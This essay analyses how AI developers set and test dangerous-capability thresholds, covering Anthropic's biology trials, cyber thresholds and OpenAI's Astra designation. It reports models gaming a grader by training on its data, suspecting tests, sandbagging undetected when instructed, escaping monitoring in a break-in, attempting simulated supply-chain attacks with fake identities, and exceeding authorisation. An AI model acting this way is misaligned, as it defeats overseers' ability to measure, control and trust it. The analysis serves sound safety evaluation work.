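In these trials, people with PhD-level training in biology write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Some can use AI, while a control group has only the internet. Graders give each protocol a score, here shown on a scale from 0 to 1, and count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results it would regard as an important signal: an average score more than 2.0 times that of the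 control group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

| Model | Time allowed | Score with AI | Ratio to control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 (later 0.61) | 1.97 | 5.8 (later 5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | – | – | 4.3 |

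The ratio for Opus 4.5 was just under 2.0, but the trial was too small to show which side of 2.0 the model was really on. It had 10 people with AI and 11 without, and Anthropic gave no confidence interval for the ratio. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, which is only a guess, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side would take about 350 people in each group. The increase from 1.82 to 1.97 could also be due to chance.

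The conditions also changed between trials. Extra time helped the control group, whose average rose from about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial to 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic then changed the Opus 4.5 score to 0.61 in its next system card, which would lower the ratio to the control score from 1.97 to 1.80 if the control score stayed the same. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but the cause could have been the model, the shorter time, the participants or the grading.

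A ratio also works poorly as a trigger when scores have a maximum. If a control group averaged 0.5, the ratio would be only 2.0 even if everyone with AI wrote a perfect protocol, so the trial could never exceed the limit. Better search engines or more experienced participants could raise the control group's score enough to keep the ratio below the limit, even if AI were no less dangerous.

In February 2026 Anthropic lowered the limit for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It argued that the stricter limit better reflects the obstacles people meet when turning a written protocol into laboratory work, which is plausible because even one critical failure can ruin a protocol. Two months later, the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old standard. Anthropic didn't move the threshold after a model crossed it, but a schedule can't give much warning if its designers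 learn what the threshold should be only as models approach it.

### Newer trials with different designs

By June 2026 Anthropic was using other exercises. For Mythos 5, it paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

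Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that the model might be near the upper threshold. The comparison is fragile, however, because if the ranking were random, non-specialists would still take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had AI, so the time it saved is the graders' opinion rather than a measurement.

In September Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. For Mythos 5.2 in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate of 15 working days without AI and 8.4 with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

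The estimates of 72.5 days for Mythos 5 and 15 days for its successor can't be compared directly, because the teams worked on different problems. The comparison with Opus 5.5 within November's exercise is more useful, but it shows only which model helped more. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the upper threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. Without that figure, outsiders can see the numbers rise but can't tell how far they are from the threshold.

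### Thresholds for capabilities and thresholds for outcomes

Cybersecurity has better tests than biology because testers can safely let a model attack a computer network built for the purpose. Even so, the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale.

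Suppose a model can carry out such an attack by itself, but only 20 vetted security researchers can use it. It meets the capability threshold but probably not the outcome threshold, because few of those users would misuse it. If the company then releases it to everyone, the model may cross the outcome threshold that day without having improved. A company with an outcome threshold therefore needs an off-cycle check whenever access changes, as well as when capability grows.

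Capability thresholds are easier to test. Anterola and colleagues propose one based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses it by completing all 32 steps in at least some attempts, within a fixed computing budget. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed two of ten, and Mythos Preview completed six of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With two successes, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and even with none it could be as high as 31%. To guard against a lucky result, the paper requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success meets that condition, so the condition adds no protection. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts. That may be acceptable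 for an alert threshold, but developers should know that one success is enough to cross it.

### Elicitation and test awareness

AI tests do not meet the assumption of stable measurement, because their results depend on elicitation, or how testers draw out a model's abilities. In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Testers can compare models by giving each the same budget, but real attackers can use more, and a given sum buys more computing each year.

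The software tools used with a model can determine whether it reaches a capability threshold. On a programming task that Anthropic uses to assess AI research ability, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the standard setup and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, so the model reached that threshold only with the experimental setup. Anthropic also concedes that getting the most scientific help from a model is still difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

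Scores can also be too high. In one test, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. Anyone who read only the score would have mistaken this for forecasting skill, so testers also need to check how a model reached its answers.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two 5.2 models, Fable and Mythos, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Unlike an aneurysm, whose size does not depend on whether it is being scanned, a model that recognises a test could hide dangerous behaviour or deliberately do badly.

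A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it changed its behaviour. But the error in test scores could still grow from one model to the next. If newer models recognised tests more often and held back each time, capability could rise while scores stayed flat. Anthropic therefore also monitors models during training, reviews records of internal use, brings in outside testers and studies the models' inner workings.

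### Rule-out tests and several indicators

One remedy is to look for evidence that a model is definitely below a threshold. A *rule-out test* measures a skill that a model would need to be dangerous. If a model can't analyse routine biological data, for example, it probably can't guide someone through a much harder project. Passing the test doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, because it may still lack other necessary skills. A *rule-in test* is more demanding and is used to find positive evidence of a dangerous capability.

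Rule-out tests take little effort to run and suited early models well, but they are only useful until models pass them. Opus 4.5 passed three of Anthropic's six short tests in computational biology, and Opus 4.6 passed all six a few months later. By then most of Anthropic's automated tests for its higher biology threshold could no longer rule anything out, so it had to rely on trials and expert opinion. Poor elicitation makes the problem worse, since a model that fails for lack of good tools can appear less capable than it is.

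A model passing a rule-out test works well as an alert threshold, at which developers start slower and more expensive tests. Those tests need to be ready by then, because the alert comes too late if the only next step is a laboratory trial that takes months.

Another remedy is to use several indicators together, combined by an average or an any-of rule as described earlier. More indicators reduce random error, but AI tests often share the same faults. If ten tests all use too small a computing budget, their average will be too low, and their agreement will make it look reliable. Developers also lack the records of harm needed to decide how much weight to give each indicator.

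A steady series of test results can mislead if nobody has set a threshold. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its test of creative biology could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which each small rise looks harmless but the total crosses an important threshold. Anthropic did not know where to set that threshold, so it declined to use the test as strong evidence that a model was safe.

### Expected-harm models

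An outcome threshold needs an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm that AI adds through each type of attack as

additional harm = *N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that each succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $180 million, so AI adds $80 million. If restrictions on access cut the model's misuse to a tenth, it adds only $8 million.

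The paper estimates that general release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause an additional $67.9 billion in cyber harm a year. It compares this with the $1 billion figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under general release to bring the estimate below $1 billion.

Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The estimate scales with a baseline of $500 billion in global cybercrime losses, but the true figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Exposure would have to fall to about 7% of the public level at the low end of that range and 0.7% at the high end. The model also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, even though nearly three-quarters of the extra harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders probably use AI most. California's figure applies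 to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones.

On the paper's assumptions, the broad conclusion that general release without strong safeguards would exceed $1 billion still holds despite these objections, because even the lowest baseline gives about $14 billion. But the model can't show whether a particular system of restricted access is good enough, which a company needs to know before release.

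The researchers did not produce a figure for biology. Existing tests mostly cover the stages at which people need information, and no agreed tests measure AI's effect on some of the later, practical stages. Multiplying guesses for those stages would produce a precise-looking number based on little evidence. The exercise is still useful because it shows which measurements are missing.

### Expert estimates and written arguments

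Experts can supply estimates where data are missing. In a formal elicitation, they give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise their own. This is better than letting the most senior person decide. However, Anterola and colleagues found that earlier research on cyberattacks had used formal elicitation with human experts for only one of the nine scenarios they considered.

Small panels can also disagree too much to give a usable result. Anthropic asks experts to rate a model's uplift from 0, no more useful than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3 and another gave it a 0. The median of these three scores is 3 and the mean is 2, so the panel's result depends on the choice of average. In April Anthropic had said it would treat top marks from at least a third of the experts,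 and no fewer than three, as a sign that a model might have reached the upper threshold, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous.

More experts would help with disagreement but not with calibration, because experts who judge that a model would help a weapons programme hardly ever learn whether they were right. Volcanologists, by contrast, eventually find out whether a volcano erupted.

Developers can also rely on a written safety argument, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. This forces a company to explain its reasoning, but a reader may not know what evidence is missing. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, even after METR had seen some unpublished material. This shows why safety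 arguments need reviewers who can see the evidence and a rule for what happens when reviewers reject an argument, although METR's finding doesn't mean that the risk was high.

### Treating "cannot rule out" as crossed

The simplest remedy is to assume that a model has crossed a threshold unless the developer can show otherwise. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic adopted them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence. Anthropic still takes this approach with its newest models.

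This rule removes the need for a precise scale and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also gives developers a reason to build better tests, since a good test might spare them an expensive safeguard. The drawback is that safeguards adopted because of uncertainty also restrict legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Thezvi estimates that the safeguards on Fable 5 interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. Those on Fable 5.2 block far fewer, but Help Net Security reports that they still stop most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model.

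Once models have passed every rule-out test, the precautionary rule leads to the same decision for each new model, whatever the measurements. That is tolerable at a lower threshold, where the response is a set of safeguards that a company can keep in place permanently. At an upper threshold, where the response might be to halt development, the rule would stop a company whenever its tests were poor, even if the danger was small.

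Developers can avoid this by requiring less evidence for cheaper responses, just as a cheaper evacuation is worth ordering at a lower probability of eruption. Anthropic roughly followed this logic with Mythos 5. It judged that the model was below the upper threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and still restricted advanced biology in the public version.

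## What happened when AI models reached thresholds

Few public records show what an AI company did when a model reached one of the company's thresholds. The most detailed record is about Astra, an OpenAI model whose cybersecurity results led the company to pause some of its work in August 2026. Two earlier cases, both about biology, led to extra safeguards but no pause.

### Astra, from first doubts to release

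OpenAI had some warning. In capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, its models' score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes a plan to treat every new model from then on as though it could reach the High level. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. Six months later it was dealing with a possible Critical one:

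| Date (2026) | Finding or decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level |
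| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with added safeguards |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff reached their conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. The escalation was therefore triggered by a jump in results during development. OpenAI had no fixed testing date that would have led staff to assess this earlier.

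OpenAI was only partly ready to respond. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, yet on 7 August some of the work already under way with Astra did not meet the new controls. OpenAI restarted the large run three weeks later. That figure understates how long the preparation took, because staff had been tightening security since July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training, to both the break-in and the Astra results, so nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have paused for the threshold alone.

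OpenAI restarted training for Astra's successors four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. This was consistent with its rule, because it was already applying the stricter controls as if Astra were Critical.

The released model has several layers of protection. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring systems are meant to catch what the model does not refuse. When testers asked for a demonstration exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, the standard version complied 2.4% of the time and the version for vetted defenders complied 92% of the time. The protection therefore depends heavily on keeping attackers out of the vetted group. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepts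 that the limits will block some legitimate defensive work.

### The evidence for the Critical designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the test was saturated and the score was one of the least informative. The score may also overstate Astra's ability, because its training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

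OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI had also retired the capture-the-flag exercises that led to its 2025 warning, because models had saturated them.

No score on either version of ExploitBench could have established whether a model had reached the Critical level, because both versions start from known flaws. The Critical level concerns *unknown* flaws in many well-protected systems, or new kinds of attack on a well-protected target. The benchmark results were good reason to suspect that a model had reached it, but the evidence that matched the definition came mostly from experts.

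OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how those experts worked. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through a browser's defences. An automated test might have counted this as a success, but the experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They told Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

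The runs took about two days of computing, but 25 days passed between the first announcement and the designation. Most of the confirmation time must have gone into other work, such as building tests and checking results. A developer could shorten confirmation by preparing the tests and targets in advance.

An outside evaluator reached a more cautious result. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The results by difficulty were:

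| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model did worse on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so these grades are a poor guide to how close a model is to a threshold. Irregular and OpenAI may have reached different conclusions because they chose different targets or because their elicitation differed, since OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The word "many" in the threshold may also explain the difference. The successes that OpenAI describes from its own expert tests are against one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that two systems are not "many", but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

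### Two precautionary decisions about biology

Anthropic made the first of these decisions on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. The ASL-3 safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as without it, which Anthropic considered too close to its limit.

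Tests before release led to the escalation, and Anthropic had prepared for it. Three months earlier, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had warned that its next model might well need ASL-3. That warning worked like an alert threshold. But about a week before releasing the new model, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold the model. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but because it came just before the requirement would have applied, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made it for those reasons or for convenience.

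In June 2025, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in July and GPT-5 as High in August, without definitive evidence that either had reached that level.

It still had not settled the question when it released Astra more than a year later. The company compares models with expert performance on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, the company also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer:

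| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of the adjustment. OpenAI thinks the last two tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave one test above its threshold and one below. OpenAI calls the designation precautionary and says further laboratory trials could change it.

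### How the three cases compare

| Question | Claude Opus 4, biology | OpenAI's models, biology | Astra, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the escalation? | Tests before release | Tests before release | A jump in results during development |
| How much warning was there? | About three months | At least one month | A general warning about High, none specific to Critical |
| How long did confirmation take? | Anthropic released the model without it | Still incomplete after 14 months | 25 days |
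| Was the response ready? | Yes | Largely | Partly, so some work stopped |
| Did the rule change? | Yes, shortly before the release | Same threshold, but some tests may go | Yes, a rewrite began within two weeks |

Testers can safely stage a cyberattack but not a biological one, so a precautionary designation may last for years in biology.

In November OpenAI designated two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, as thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so further growth in this capability cannot trigger a new tier. An aneurysm programme can stop measuring at 5.5 cm because surgery removes most of the danger. But safeguards do not remove a model's capability, and a more capable model may need stronger safeguards.

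### Two readings of the Astra case

On the favourable reading, the schedule worked as intended, because OpenAI had defined the danger in advance, acted while the evidence was still uncertain, and told the public within a day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also informed the White House voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also let outside organisations test the model and its safeguards before release.

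On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which is further evidence that safety concerns could stop a product. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. These were problems with the model's behaviour, so the decision provides little evidence about capability thresholds.

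A critical reading is that OpenAI decided whether its own safeguards were sufficient while it had a product to sell. An internal group advised that they were, the company's leaders agreed, and OpenAI published only a summary of the report behind the decision. It released Astra two days after the designation. The UK government's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether monitors would catch Astra when it works as an agent, and noted that it had little time. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, criticises the launch announcement for leaving out unfavourable results from outside testers. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. OpenAI did describe these results in the longer system card.

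Both readings fit the facts because they concern different decisions. The start of the pause is evidence that the threshold had force, since a written definition and worrying results led OpenAI to stop work at some expense. The decision to resume is evidence of self-judgement, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no measurable standard, so the company could decide for itself when to resume. Commercial pressure could most easily have influenced that second decision. It may not have, but the public record is too thin to rule it out.

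### Crossings that nobody reports

All three cases come from companies that noticed a possible crossing and chose to announce it. If ten models had crossed thresholds but developers had noticed only three and responded well to those, the public would see the same three successes as if only three had crossed. Companies that test less would also report fewer crossings and could look safer than companies that test more.

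OpenAI may already have missed a model crossing its Critical threshold. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had not designated any model Critical at the time. The break-in shows that a model can be more dangerous than its developer believes, but it does not prove that this model met the definition of Critical.

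Models could also hide that they have crossed a threshold by deliberately doing badly on tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and conceal it, the company's monitors often failed to notice. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this unprompted. Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did something similar in biology, where OpenAI's own tests showed little progress but one outside evaluator found large improvements. This discrepancy is weak evidence because the evaluators used different tests and may have measured different skills.

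False alarms are just as hard to count. If Astra causes no disaster, either the safeguards worked or the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared, and nobody will release a copy without safeguards to find out which. Aneurysm researchers have the same difficulty with patients whose aneurysms exceed 5.5 cm, but they could randomise thousands of patients with smaller ones. Three cases are also too few to estimate how often such schedules fail. Even if all three responses had been flawless and the cases independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.
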